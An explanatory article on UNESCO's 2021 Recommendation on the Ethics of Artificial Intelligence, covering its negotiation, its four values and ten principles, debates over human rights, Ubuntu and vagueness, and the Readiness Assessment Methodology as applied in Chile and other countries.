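# The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: Values, Principles and Reception

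## What the Recommendation is and how it was negotiated

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is a non-binding international text on how governments, companies and others should make and use artificial intelligence (AI). The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization, adopted it in Paris on 23 November 2021, and the printed edition followed in 2022. It sets out four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas in which states should act. Nearly every country belonged to UNESCO at the time, but the United States did not.

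### UNESCO and the force of its recommendations

UNESCO is a specialised agency of the United Nations, with its own members, budget and founding treaty. The treaty, the *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), dates from November 1945 and commits the agency to furthering peace through collaboration in education, science and culture. It also forbids the agency to intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, so UNESCO cannot regulate an AI company or overrule a ministry. The General Conference, where all member states meet every two years and have one vote each, makes the main decisions.

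UNESCO's General Conference can adopt conventions or recommendations for its members. A convention is a treaty that needs a two-thirds majority and binds only the states that later ratify it. A recommendation needs a simple majority, is not ratified, and places no state under a legal duty to do what it recommends. Its adoption creates only procedural duties. Article IV of UNESCO's Constitution obliges each member to submit a new recommendation to its competent national authorities within a year, and Article VIII obliges it to report on what it has done. A government that submits the text to its parliament, decides to change nothing and reports that decision to UNESCO has arguably met these duties in full.

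Lawyers call agreed texts of this kind soft law because they guide states but do not legally bind them. Soft law is usually said to oblige states in other ways. The Right to Education Initiative, in *UNESCO instruments*, describes states as "politically and morally obliged" to implement UNESCO's older recommendations on education. How much such an obligation influences a state presumably depends on who monitors compliance and what they can do if the state ignores it.

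### What counts as AI, and who counts as an AI actor

The Recommendation describes the ethically relevant features of AI systems instead of giving a single definition of AI, which, according to paragraph 2, would have to change as the technology changed. It covers systems that process data and information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", which typically includes some reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. These systems combine models and algorithms so that they can learn and perform cognitive tasks, with varying degrees of autonomy. They include both machine learning and older kinds of machine reasoning, such as scheduling and search.

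Delegates argued over even this loose wording. Some thought of AI systems as technological systems, others as socio-technological ones, which would include the people and institutions around the software. They settled the argument by deleting the adjective and keeping "AI systems", so as to cover the broadest range. A statute would need a more precise definition, because a court has to know what a fine applies to. The Recommendation imposes no fines, so a loose definition is workable, and nobody needs to amend it when a new technique appears.

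Two more terms recur throughout the Recommendation. The AI system life cycle runs from research, design and development through deployment and use to disassembly and termination, and includes trade, financing and maintenance. An AI actor is any person or organisation involved in at least one of those stages. This broad definition covers programmers, universities, companies and end-users, as well as states when they build or buy AI.

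The document opens with a preamble, which is unnumbered except for its last three clauses. In these, the General Conference adopts the text and recommends it to states. The numbering then restarts, with paragraphs 1 to 4 covering the scope, 5 to 8 the aims, 9 to 47 the values and principles, and 48 to 130 the eleven policy areas. Paragraphs 131 to 141 deal with monitoring, use, promotion and final provisions.

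### From mandate to draft, 2019 to 2020

UNESCO's rules shaped the timetable. As printed in its *Manual of the General Conference* (1996), they require a preliminary study before states take up a proposal, and they forbid the General Conference to vote on a recommendation before the ordinary session after the one that ordered it, which in practice means a wait of at least two years. Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, dated the start of the initiative to 2018, according to Inter Press Service. In 2019 UNESCO's World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST) produced a *Preliminary Study on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Paragraph 3 of the Recommendation draws on this study in its attention to education, science, culture, and communication and information. In November 2019 the General Conference gave the formal mandate in 40 C/Resolution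 37, instructing the Director-General to bring a draft to the next session in 2021. States chose from the outset to draft a recommendation, which is a weaker instrument than a convention.

In March 2020 Azoulay appointed the Ad Hoc Expert Group, 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions. They worked online because of the pandemic and finished a first version by early May, after about six weeks.

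A public consultation followed from June to August. The cover note to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists more than 800 responses to an online survey, more than 500 participants in regional meetings and about 500 in workshops that partner organisations ran. Together they produced over 50,000 comments. That is nearly thirty for each response or participant, so the total reflects how closely people read the draft more than how many read it.

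The experts then had a few weeks to revise. Under the rules, a preliminary report should reach governments fourteen months before the session, in this case by about 9 September 2020. The revised draft is dated 7 September. Governments had until the end of the year to reply in writing. Forty-eight member states, about a quarter of the membership, replied, as did two observers.

### The negotiations of 2021

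Experts and officials were responsible for the text until governments took it over in 2021. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) is the best record of the governments' negotiations, but the rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, mostly named states only when they asked for their positions to be recorded. Russia and Iran asked often, so they appear often in the report. Other states may have objected just as firmly without asking to be named.

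Around 300 participants from 102 member states met online from 26 to 30 April. By the end of the week they had covered only a small part of the text, even though the chairperson, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, had persuaded them to discuss only substantive and highly important amendments. One agreed test was whether an amendment preserved "the effectiveness of this non-binding instrument".

Most of the bargaining then took place in informal consultations between the two formal sessions. Over three weeks and more than forty hours of talks, 130 experts from 70 countries worked through over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. They could not make decisions there, but largely the same people returned for the second formal session, from 21 to 25 June, and approved most paragraphs one by one as the consultations had left them. Some states reopened points at that session, as any state was still free to do.

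The General Conference adopted the result in November. The adopting clause is dated 23 November, and the session closed on the 24th, but some news reports give a later day. JURIST's *UN countries adopt first global agreement on AI ethics* (2021) has "Thursday", which was the 25th, and Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* has 25 November. Reporters probably confused the adoption with a presentation to journalists in Paris that Thursday. According to UNESCO's press release, which India Education Diary reprinted as *UNESCO member states adopt the first ever global agreement*, Azoulay was presenting a standard that states had already adopted.

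### How binding, and how close to law?

Several of the hardest arguments were about how strong the text as a whole should be. Comparing the experts' draft of September 2020 with the final version shows where governments weakened it.

| Matter | Draft of September 2020 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| How states apply it | No mention of voluntariness | "on a voluntary basis" |
| What ethical values do for policy and legal norms | "can powerfully shape" their development | "can help develop and implement" them |
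| Role of ethical standards across countries | "harmonizing AI-related legal norms" | "developing AI-related norms" |
| Where the framework finds its basis | Ethics stands first in the list | Legal frameworks and human rights stand first, then ethics |
| Business | States "ensure assumption of responsibilities" by companies | States "engage" companies so that they "play their respective roles" |

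Russia proposed the words "on a voluntary basis". Several states thought the phrase redundant, and they were legally correct, since a recommendation is not binding, but they accepted it. During talks on the business clause, the last to be settled, delegates who wanted firmer language argued that the text should not become much weaker because the preceding clause already contained the word "voluntary". They had already made a similar argument against Russia and Iran, who wanted the paragraph on open data to refer to domestic legislation. They said the reference was unnecessary because a non-binding text could not override national law. The Recommendation's non-binding form therefore made Russia's caveat easier to accept and gave other states a reason to refuse further ones.

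A second dispute was about UNESCO's own role. Under the draft, UNESCO would develop tools for states, including a methodology for assessing how ready a country is to apply the text. Russia wanted such tools to be available only "upon request" and objected that the section on monitoring put too much weight on evaluation, which it did not consider UNESCO's business. Many states disagreed. They also pointed out that the word "interested" had already been added before "Member States" in paragraph 49 during the informal consultations, so UNESCO would work only with governments that wanted its help. Russia still reserved its position. The word "interested" probably matters more than the voluntariness clause, which changed nothing in law, because governments can use the new wording to decline a UNESCO assessment.

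The disagreement over law and ethics was more fundamental. Some states, which the rapporteur did not name, wanted ethical values to supplement existing law without replacing or shaping it. They worried that talk of new ethics for a new technology would suggest that human rights law was no longer fit for purpose and that softer principles could replace it. Their fear was reasonable, because a company or government can interpret "fairness" as it likes, whereas a treaty right has a text and case law behind it. But many delegates thought the proposed amendments would completely change the paragraph, and the chair of the expert group assured the meeting that nobody intended to replace law. On this view, ethics helps people think about questions that legislators have not yet addressed.

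The compromise puts human rights law first and uses ethical values for guidance because the technology moves fast. The preamble no longer includes the experts' complaint about "the lack of agility of the law". The idea of harmonising legal norms was also dropped, because some states objected that no one had an international mandate to do that and that a variety of national rules might leave room for improvement. Russia considered even "developing" norms premature. When Iran and Russia tried to delete a reference to the "precedence of human rights" from paragraph 65, the meeting kept the original wording.

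### What "adopted by 193 member states" means

UNESCO describes the text as adopted "by acclamation by 193 Member States". Acclamation means approval without a counted vote, so 193 is the size of the membership in November 2021. It also means that no state forced a vote, including those, like Russia, that had put reservations on record in June. Adoption required only a simple majority.

The phrase does not mean that 193 governments signed or ratified the Recommendation. Under UNESCO's rules, only the President of the General Conference and the Director-General sign a recommendation, to authenticate it, so Computer Weekly's description of the United States as "not a signatory" applies to every state. Not all 193 governments negotiated the wording, since 91 of them sent nobody to the formal sessions. The phrase is also not evidence that any of them later changed a law or practice.

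The United States was not included in the count. It had left UNESCO in 1984 and stayed away for two decades. Its second departure formally took effect on 1 January 2019, according to UN News (2023), so in the 2021 talks it was only a non-member observer, like the Holy See. It rejoined as the 194th member on 10 July 2023, more than a year and a half after the Recommendation was adopted, according to a UNESCO press release reproduced in India Education Diary's *The United States becomes the 194th Member State of UNESCO*. AI was part of the reason it returned. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, told a Senate committee that UNESCO was working on norms and standards for AI and said, "We want to be there", as Smithsonian magazine reported.

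The return was short, as the U.S. State Department (2025) announced a third withdrawal on 22 July 2025, citing among other things UNESCO's "divisive social and cultural causes" and its admission of Palestine as a member state. Under UNESCO's Constitution, such a notice takes effect on 31 December of the following year, and the department confirmed that the United States would remain a full member until 31 December 2026. There has been no sign of a reversal. On 30 September 2026, the Chinese news site 环球网, in *“美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026), still listed UNESCO among the bodies that Washington had announced it would leave. As of early December 2026, the United States is still one of the member states to which the Recommendation is addressed, but from January it will not even have a duty to report.

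## The four values and ten principles, and how they work together

Paragraphs 9 to 47 of the Recommendation set out its ethical content as values and principles. The values are motivating ideals, and the principles "unpack" them into terms a government could write into policy. Under paragraph 9, everyone involved with AI should respect both, with new legislation only "where needed and appropriate". Governments softened the preamble in 2021, but several principles became firmer between the experts' draft of September 2020 and the adopted text.

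### The four values

The first value is respect for human rights, fundamental freedoms and human dignity (paragraphs 13 to 16). It ties the text to existing treaty law and adds that no person or community should be "harmed or subordinated" at any stage of an AI system's life cycle, whereas the draft protected only individuals. The final wording on discrimination, however, is narrower. The draft named sexual orientation and gender identity among the characteristics that make no difference to a person's dignity. Delegates could not agree on the list in April 2021. The version they later agreed on adds race, colour and descent, drops sexual orientation and gender identity, and ends with "any other grounds", a phrase that governments can use to protect gay people or ignore.

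Unlike most human rights treaties, the Recommendation also covers the natural world, through the value of environment and ecosystem flourishing (paragraphs 17 and 18). Under this value, AI actors should obey environmental law and cut the carbon footprint of their systems. The reasoning is slightly odd, since paragraph 17 justifies protecting ecosystems partly on the ground that humans and other living beings need them to benefit from AI.

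Diversity and inclusiveness (paragraphs 19 to 21) is about who takes part. It also treats the use of AI as optional, which arguably protects people who would rather not use it. Under paragraph 21, AI actors must never exploit a country's lack of infrastructure, skills or laws. That would presumably cover a company that tests a risky product in a poor country because no law there forbids it.

The value of living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies (paragraphs 22 to 24) is the most unusual of the four. Paragraph 23 describes every human as part of "a greater whole" and calls for an "organic, immediate, uncalculated bond of solidarity". The United Kingdom asked where this came from, and UNESCO's rapporteur recorded the answer as Ubuntu, a body of African thought about personhood often summed up as "I am because we are". Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African philosopher who helped draft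 the text, wrote that the clause was also meant to include Buddhism and Taoism, according to Yilma (2025) in *Ethics of AI in Africa*.

The experts' draft was closer to Ubuntu than the adopted text. It called this value "living in harmony and peace", described a greater whole that "is diminished when others are diminished in any way", and asked people to tend towards consensus. In the adopted text, the whole "thrives" when its parts can thrive, and care for others replaces consensus and harmony. Scholars Yilma cites define Ubuntu by solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus, so the editing removed two of the four ideals.

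### The ten principles

1. Proportionality and do no harm (25–26): AI actors should use AI only as far as a legitimate aim requires, and should assess and prevent possible harm.
2. Safety and security (27): AI actors should prevent unwanted harms and close vulnerabilities to attack.
3. Fairness and non-discrimination (28–30): AI actors should avoid biased outcomes and offer a remedy for them, while states widen access to AI within and between countries.
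4. Sustainability (31): Assessment of AI's human, social, cultural, economic and environmental effects should be continuous, with the UN's Sustainable Development Goals as a reference.
5. Right to privacy, and data protection (32–34): States should set up data protection frameworks that courts can uphold, and AI actors should build privacy into their designs.
6. Human oversight and determination (35–36): A person or an existing legal entity should always be answerable for an AI system.
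7. Transparency and explainability (37–41): People should know when AI has influenced a decision about them, and should be able to learn the reasons and seek a correction.
8. Responsibility and accountability (42–43): AI actors should answer for decisions based on AI according to their role, under audit and with protection for whistle-blowers.
9. Awareness and literacy (44–45): Governments, companies, educators and the media should teach the public enough about AI and data to make informed choices.
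10. Multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance and collaboration (46–47): States may regulate data within their territories, and should let affected groups, including marginalised ones, take part in governing AI.

Even the shorter principles were contested. Russia and Iran said that their laws did not recognise whistle-blowers as a distinct group, so protecting them would be meaningless there. The majority kept the protection because some countries might treat whistle-blowers as a threat. On fairness, the draft gave the most advanced countries an "obligation of solidarity" with the least advanced, which the final text calls a "responsibility". Delegates also argued over which of the text's entitlements to call rights. They kept the word "right" for privacy but removed it for access to information and for being told about algorithmic processing, which matters when principles conflict.

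### Proportionality and do no harm

ForHumanity's *BOK Proportionality Study* (2025) describes proportionality in law as a safeguard against excessive government power, most relevant to rights that a state may restrict for an important public purpose. The Recommendation applies the same idea to every AI actor, and to technical choices as well as official acts.

Paragraph 25 provides the general rule that nothing in the AI life cycle shall exceed what is necessary for a legitimate aim. Under paragraph 26, anyone who wants to use AI then has to justify the method in three ways:

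- it should be appropriate and proportional to a given legitimate aim;
- it should not infringe the Recommendation's foundational values, and in particular must not violate or abuse human rights;
- it should suit the context and rest on "rigorous scientific foundations".

The draft applied its version of this test only to the choice of an AI method. The final text also applies it to "the choice to use AI systems", so a government has to consider not using AI. Karliuk (2023), in *Proportionality principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, recommends the same extension. Karliuk's own test covers necessity, desirability and suitability, but Karliuk does not present it as an interpretation of UNESCO's clause.

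Two stricter rules follow the test. The first is that "final human determination should apply" where a decision is irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death. The draft applied this rule only to life-and-death decisions. The second, which the draft lacked, is that AI "should not be used" for mass surveillance or social scoring. Neither term has a definition in the text, but social scoring usually means rating people on their general behaviour and treating them better or worse accordingly.

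Global Partners Digital (GPD), a group that works on human rights in digital policy, followed the negotiations closely. GPD's *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) welcomes the new sentence as a call for prohibition, which is a generous reading of "should not" in a voluntary text. Still, governments seem to have added the sentence themselves in May or June 2021, and the rapporteur recorded no objection to it.

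To see how the test might work, suppose a city wants cameras in its metro to compare every passenger's face with a list of people wanted for violent crimes.

The aim is legitimate. Whether the method is proportional depends on the alternatives, such as ordinary police work or cameras that officers consult only after a crime. The system also raises human rights concerns because it would process the faces of every traveller, nearly all of them innocent, and might discourage some from travelling to a demonstration. The city would need a lawful basis for this and a reason why no milder measure would work.

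The scientific question is partly arithmetic. Suppose a million people travel each day, 20 of them are on the list, and the software finds 18 of those. If it also wrongly matches one innocent passenger in 10,000, it will produce about 100 false alerts a day, and fewer than one alert in six will be correct. If the errors fall more heavily on one ethnic group, the system also fails on fairness. An officer should check each match before anyone is arrested, but these checks do not reduce the number of people scanned.

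Even if the city passed all three parts, the last sentence of paragraph 26 might still rule out the system, because scanning every passenger looks like mass surveillance. The city could answer that its purpose is to catch criminals and that surveillance is only the means. The text does not settle this. Face recognition would be much easier to justify as an optional way to pay, with consent and a ticket machine beside it. The test therefore applies to a particular use of a technology, so the same software can pass in one station and fail in another.

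### Safety and security

The safety principle is a single two-sentence paragraph of fewer than seventy words, while the transparency principle has five paragraphs. Under the first sentence, AI actors should avoid, address, prevent and eliminate both unwanted harms ("safety risks") and vulnerabilities to attack ("security risks") throughout the life cycle. The draft called only for avoiding them. Eliminating these risks is a high standard, probably an unattainable one, and the paragraph does not specify how much remaining risk would be acceptable or who should decide.

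The second sentence proposes only privacy-protective frameworks for access to data, so that developers can train and validate their models on better data. This is a narrow means. Poor data causes many failures, but a well-trained system can also do harm because someone misuses it or its designers gave it the wrong goal, and the paragraph proposes nothing specific for those cases.

### Human oversight and legal personality

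Paragraph 35 asks states to make sure it is always possible to trace ethical and legal responsibility for an AI system to "physical persons or to existing legal entities". A legal entity is a body, such as a company, that can own property, sign contracts and be sued. The word "existing" seems to rule out a new kind of entity for AI, and paragraph 68 explicitly tells states not to give AI systems legal personality. One reason for the rule is that a company could otherwise shift liability for damage to its software, which has no money to pay for it.

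Most delegates strongly supported this. Japan commented that states should leave the question open, because there was no international consensus and it might become relevant later. The Recommendation is not binding, so the question remains legally open.

Philosophers disagree about whether AI could be a person in the moral sense. In *The ethics of artificial intelligence through the lens of Ubuntu*, van Norren (2020) discusses the philosopher Wareham's suggestion that an African account of personhood could include AI, since AI might take part in relationships of identity and solidarity. Van Norren rejects this, arguing that a machine has no *ntu*, or life force, and cannot feel or grow morally.

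Humans can give up control of some steps and still be responsible for the outcome. Paragraph 36 lets them "cede control in limited contexts" for reasons of efficacy, as long as that decision is theirs. For example, a hospital could let software sort scans overnight but would remain answerable for any tumours the software missed. The text does not specify how limited the context has to be. Paragraph 42 also spreads responsibility widely by assigning it to AI actors, including end-users, according to their role, so a nurse who followed the software's advice might carry some of the blame.

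The end of paragraph 36 states that "as a rule" humans should not cede life and death decisions to AI, which implies exceptions. In April 2021 GPD had objected that "life and death" was far too narrow, and gave criminal sentencing as another decision that humans should make. The final text added decisions that are hard to reverse, which probably include prison sentences. GPD still found the final wording too weak, and wanted human oversight wherever an AI decision might have legal effects or serious consequences for human rights.

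It is unclear whether the values and principles apply to war. The draft listed "weaponization" among the ethical issues that AI raises, but the final text has "security and policing, dual use" instead. Kaushik (2022), in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, thought the Recommendation probably referred to military uses and asked for clarification.

### Transparency and explainability

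Transparency lets people find out that an organisation is using a system, how each stage was put in place, and what safeguards exist. Explainability concerns whether they can understand the system. Paragraph 40 defines it as giving insight into a system's outcomes and into the input, output and functioning of "each algorithmic building block". A company that publishes a model's code in full, for instance, can be transparent without explaining anything.

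Paragraph 38 sets out the practical duties. Organisations should tell people when AI has informed or made a decision, and let them ask for more information. If the decision affects someone's rights and freedoms, that person should have access to the reasons and be able to make their case to a named member of staff who can review and correct the decision. The draft gave people a "right to be aware" of AI decisions but no one to complain to. The final text uses weaker language, but its procedure is more useful. Iran wanted states to be informed of such decisions too, on grounds of security and stability, but the final text mentions only people.

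Paragraph 39 adds that a serious threat to human rights may require the sharing of "code or datasets". Singapore objected that the clause does not specify who would receive them. It argued that, without this detail, the requirement might infringe privacy and intellectual property and compromise cybersecurity. The objection is fair, because giving a dataset to a court-appointed auditor is very different from posting it online. A state that turns this clause into law would have to name the recipient.

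Large neural networks, which include today's language models, are hard to reconcile with paragraph 40. Such a network computes its answers using billions of numbers learned in training, most of which have no individual meaning that a person could state. Researchers can trace parts of the computation, but nobody can yet explain the contribution of every building block. A language model can write out reasons for its answer, but those reasons may not match the process that produced it. An organisation can often test the model from outside, for instance by checking whether a loan applicant with a higher income would have been accepted. That may be enough for the "meaningful explanation" that paragraph 40 requires for decisions with lasting or risky effects, but it does not meet the fuller definition of explainability.

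The Recommendation leaves room for this. It says only that outcomes should "aim to be" understandable, and that the level of explanation should fit the context. Paragraph 37 also notes that a lack of transparency limits the areas in which anyone can legally use a system. Together with the proportionality test, this suggests that an opaque model may be acceptable for recommending films but not for deciding who gets bail, where a simpler method might do.

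### When principles conflict

The draft stated that "in any practical context there are inevitable trade-offs" among the values and principles, and that people should set priorities "without compromising other principles or values in the process", which is hard to do if the trade-offs are real. The adopted paragraph 11 says instead that "there may be tensions". The change is substantive because, if conflict is only possible, an organisation first has to show that it exists. Karliuk similarly argues that some apparent conflicts between AI principles are false dichotomies.

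Paragraph 11 calls for any remaining conflicts to be assessed case by case, taking account of proportionality and complying with human rights. Any limit on a right must have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. The draft mentioned human rights only as a guide for the people consulted. In effect, the final text sets a rough order of priority, in which rights can be limited only under strict conditions and everything else can be weighed case by case.

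Suppose a hospital could make its diagnostic software more transparent by releasing the patient records used to train it. The Recommendation calls privacy a right, whereas delegates removed that label from information about algorithms, so privacy should normally prevail. That might change if a patient needed some of the data to challenge a decision in court, because paragraph 37 links transparency to the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy.

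### Are the principles too vague?

Critics doubt that lists like this can decide real cases. *Ethics of AI* (2021), a review of the research literature, reports that most organisations are reluctant to adopt AI principles because terms such as "fairness" and "human dignity" are defined so vaguely. It also suggests that the policymakers who draft the principles may not understand how developers build AI systems. The review is about AI principles in general, but both terms are central to UNESCO's text. GPD criticises the Recommendation itself for vagueness, saying that governments could interpret terms such as "ethical values", "quality of life" and "just" societies as they like, even in ways that conflict with their human rights obligations.

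A related worry is that vague wording can hide disagreement. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) treats it as a benefit that different parties can support the same principles for different reasons, but notes that they may still disagree about what the principles mean, whom they bind and how to apply them. UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation by acclamation in November 2021, but they may likewise disagree about what its principles require.

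The usual reply is that human rights law supplies the missing precision. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) goes further and proposes replacing many of the principles with human rights, which it considers a more consistent and complete framework. Its case rests partly on how much the two already overlap. In a survey it cites of 84 lists of AI principles, 60 included avoiding harm and 47 included privacy. UNESCO's text keeps the principles but puts human rights above them. GPD, which had criticised the whole "ethical" approach in April 2021, found the final version more clearly grounded in human rights law.

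This answers a good part of the objection. "Fairness" may be vague, but courts have decided many cases about discrimination and privacy, and the proportionality test gives officials definite questions. But this works only where a right is at stake. Suppose a larger model reads X-rays slightly more accurately than a small one but uses ten times the electricity. The small model is better for sustainability and the large one for patients' health, and human rights law is little help in weighing a difference of that size. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* raises two more difficulties. The negative rights that nearly everyone accepts, which protect people from interference, are limited in scope. Human rights doctrine also mainly governs relations between states and individuals, so it is unclear how it would guide an artificial agent.

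The Recommendation also lacks enforcement, which clearer definitions would not provide. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) criticises it for failing to hold industry meaningfully accountable and for not connecting ethics teaching with the places where engineers design AI systems.

### Ubuntu and the priority of human rights

Putting human rights first creates a different problem for critics who regard the human rights framework as Western. In a paper that predates the Recommendation and examines the principles in UNESCO's 2019 preliminary study, van Norren says that an African framework would start from human relations, including those with ancestors and future generations, and that autonomy would belong to the group as well as the individual. Ubuntu also favours openness among members of the group over privacy from one another. Van Norren later developed the paper into a journal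 article, *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective* (2023).

The drafters did try to include such views. In the Rathenau Instituut's *Trustworthiness of AI is mainly a socio-technical concept*, Ruttkamp-Bloem said that putting values at the centre brought in perspectives that a "dominant Northern vision" would have missed. But Ubuntu influenced one of the values much more than the principles. The closest the ten principles come to it is the advanced countries' responsibility of solidarity. The text moved away from Ubuntu on privacy, since the draft protected privacy "both at the personal and collective level" and the final version omits that phrase.

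Yilma, of the University of Leeds, doubts that a fuller treatment would have helped. Yilma argues that UNESCO adopted the idea of interconnectedness without any context, and that Ubuntu itself is too unclear to guide AI because a developer cannot tell what "a person is a person through others" requires of a design. Yilma also disputes that Ubuntu represents the whole continent. Of the five national AI strategies in the study (Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda), only Benin's reflects anything like it, and only indirectly. That sample is small and limited to strategies available in English, and a government may leave a philosophy out of a policy paper for many reasons. The objection about design, which is again about vagueness, is harder to answer, but supporters of Ubuntu have made some concrete proposals. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes a proposal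 to treat data as a shared resource under cooperative control.

In a feminist critique reported in the same article, Mensah and van Wynsberghe warn that patriarchal interpretations of Ubuntu may reproduce marginalisation. Their warning is probably the best argument for the order the Recommendation adopts. A woman whose community invokes harmony to silence her can appeal to an individual right, and under paragraph 11 the community would have to justify any limit on it.

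## From text to national policy: the eleven policy areas and the readiness assessment

More than half of the Recommendation's numbered paragraphs are instructions to governments in the eleven policy areas, which apply the ten principles to fields such as schools, hospitals and the labour market. No state has to follow them, so UNESCO relies mainly on two tools to turn them into national policy, one that assesses how ready a country is and one that assesses a single AI system.

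### What the policy areas demand

The areas vary in length from three paragraphs on the environment to seventeen on governance. One demand from each shows the range of what UNESCO's member states agreed to:

1. Ethical impact assessment (50–53): Governments should set out a procedure for assessing AI systems, with external review, particularly for public authorities.
2. Ethical governance and stewardship (54–70): If an AI system would violate a state's human rights obligations, the state should prohibit its use (57).
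3. Data policy (71–77): People should be able to see and erase their personal data in AI systems, with limited exceptions (73).
4. Development and international cooperation (78–83): States should help researchers from poorer countries to join and lead international AI research (81).
5. Environment and ecosystems (84–86): Nobody should use AI where its environmental harm is disproportionate (86).
6. Gender (87–93): States should set aside public money for schemes that respond to the needs of women and girls (88).
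7. Culture (94–100): Recommendation algorithms should make local content easier to find (98).
8. Education and research (101–111): States should develop AI ethics curricula for all levels of education (106).
9. Communication and information (112–115): Platforms that remove a user's content should promptly explain why and allow an appeal (113).
10. Economy and labour (116–120): Workers at risk from AI should get a fair transition, with retraining and a safety net for those who cannot retrain (118).
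11. Health and social well-being (121–130): Humans should always take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment (123).

Some of these are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a budget includes money for women in technology. But paragraph 89 asks states to ensure that AI eliminates existing gender gaps, including the wage gap and the unequal sharing of unpaid work, which is far more than any AI policy could plausibly achieve.

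A few clauses were ahead of their time. Governments adopted the text a year before the release of ChatGPT, yet paragraph 125 covers companion chatbots and the use of AI to exploit people's cognitive biases. Paragraph 124 mentions depression, social isolation and addiction, and paragraph 99 mentions the owners of works that developers use to train AI. But none of these clauses contains a specific rule, and states only have to commission research, make an assessment or write guidelines.

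### How a readiness assessment works

A small ministry cannot act on 81 paragraphs at once, and may not know which ones its country's laws already satisfy. Paragraph 49 therefore commits UNESCO to developing a way for "interested" states to assess how ready they are to implement the Recommendation. The resulting *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), or RAM, is a long questionnaire with a plan for answering it. UNESCO's staff drafted it with more than twenty outside experts and launched it in Prague in December 2022.

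The plan is only an example, which UNESCO's field offices can adapt to the country and the budget. It has seven steps:

1. UNESCO chooses a country after consulting its field offices, or a government asks for an assessment.
2. UNESCO secures high-level political support and sets up a national team, ideally with members from its own staff, several ministries, universities, civil society and business.
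3. A local consultant or partner organisation coordinates the team and combines its answers.
4. At a public launch, UNESCO trains the team, which then agrees on a plan with milestones.
5. A mid-term workshop deals with missing answers. The team may have to go back to senior officials for data that was hard to get.
6. At a concluding workshop, the team presents a draft report to a wider group and collects comments.
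7. UNESCO publishes the final report with a roadmap, drawn up in consultation with the government, of the institutions that the country needs to build or strengthen.

A government can later ask UNESCO to repeat the exercise and measure its progress.

The questionnaire opens with general questions, such as whether the government tells people when AI profiles them or makes decisions about them in public services. The rest covers five dimensions:

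| Dimension | Examples of what the team has to find out |
|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | Whether courts or regulators can demand information about an AI system's inner workings; whether officials need special approval to buy one |
| Social and cultural | Whether there is online material for training AI in the country's indigenous languages; how wide the gender gap in internet use is |
| Scientific and educational | How many publications on AI ethics the country produces per head; whether schools and universities teach the subject |
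| Economic | What share of job vacancies require AI skills; whether there is a strategy for AI's effects on workers |
| Technological and infrastructural | What share of the population has electricity; how far away the nearest data centre is |

The RAM uses scores from other organisations' indexes, for example on cybersecurity and open data, but does not produce an overall score. UNESCO says the aim is not to rank countries. The lack of a ranking probably makes governments more willing to take part and admit weaknesses, but it also makes it harder for journalists and voters to see which governments are behind.

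Many of the numerical indicators measure a country's wealth and technical capacity more than its ethics. A state with fast broadband and many AI patents and data centres will look well prepared on those measures even if its police misuse AI. The legal questions are more relevant to the Recommendation, and UNESCO tries to find out more than whether laws exist. The team has to state more than twenty times whether anyone has assessed how well a law, policy or strategy works. The truthful answer will often be no, especially where the law is new, and the RAM provides no method for doing the assessment.

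### Chile and the countries that followed

Chile was the first country to complete the RAM and publish its report, according to indicelatam.cl, the website of a Latin American AI index. The assessment had four phases and took less than a year. UNESCO hired a Chilean consultancy, Foresight, which worked directly with a government ministry. Chile then launched a national AI policy and introduced an AI bill, and UNESCO has since used the country as an example for others.

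This is the sequence UNESCO hopes for, but it doesn't establish that the assessment produced the bill. IFACCA, an international federation of arts councils, listed the news under a headline in which Chile acted "following" UNESCO, which can mean either that Chile did what UNESCO advised or that it acted afterwards. A government willing to go first was presumably already interested in regulating AI.

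More recent assessments raise a question about independence. Under UNESCO's design, an independent consultant or research organisation conducts the assessment, but is supported by a team that includes the government. In India, UNESCO developed the report with the IndiaAI Mission, which is a government programme, and with the law firm Ikigai Law as implementing partner. They consulted more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and civil society, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026).

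El Salvador's National Artificial Intelligence Agency likewise cooperated on its country's report. The assessment found strong legal structures, including laws on data protection and cybersecurity, and Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* describes the country as a regional leader on readiness indicators. That may well be right about the laws as written, but a government agency has little reason to press the question of whether officials obey them. However, ministries are more likely to act on a report they helped to write, and UNESCO cannot make them act on one they dislike.

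UNESCO's count of countries has grown quickly, but the published figures measure different things:

- About 50 countries were working with the RAM when indicelatam.cl described Chile's experience. Fourteen of them were in Latin America, where apparently only Chile had published a report, although Uruguay, the Dominican Republic and Cuba were close.
- UNESCO reported that in 2024 it assisted 60 member states in integrating the Recommendation's principles into national laws and policies. A state can receive such assistance without passing anything.
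- A UNESCO release of December 2025 put the number of countries at 80.

The number of finished reports must be lower than any of these counts, and new countries are still starting. UNESCO and the consultancy PMCG opened Ukraine's assessment at an event in Kyiv (PMCG, *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine*), and Kazakhstan began in May 2026 (AI Spectrum India, *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology*, 2026). Bangladesh has finished, and the UN Development Programme put its report online in November 2025 (UNDP, *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report*, 2025).

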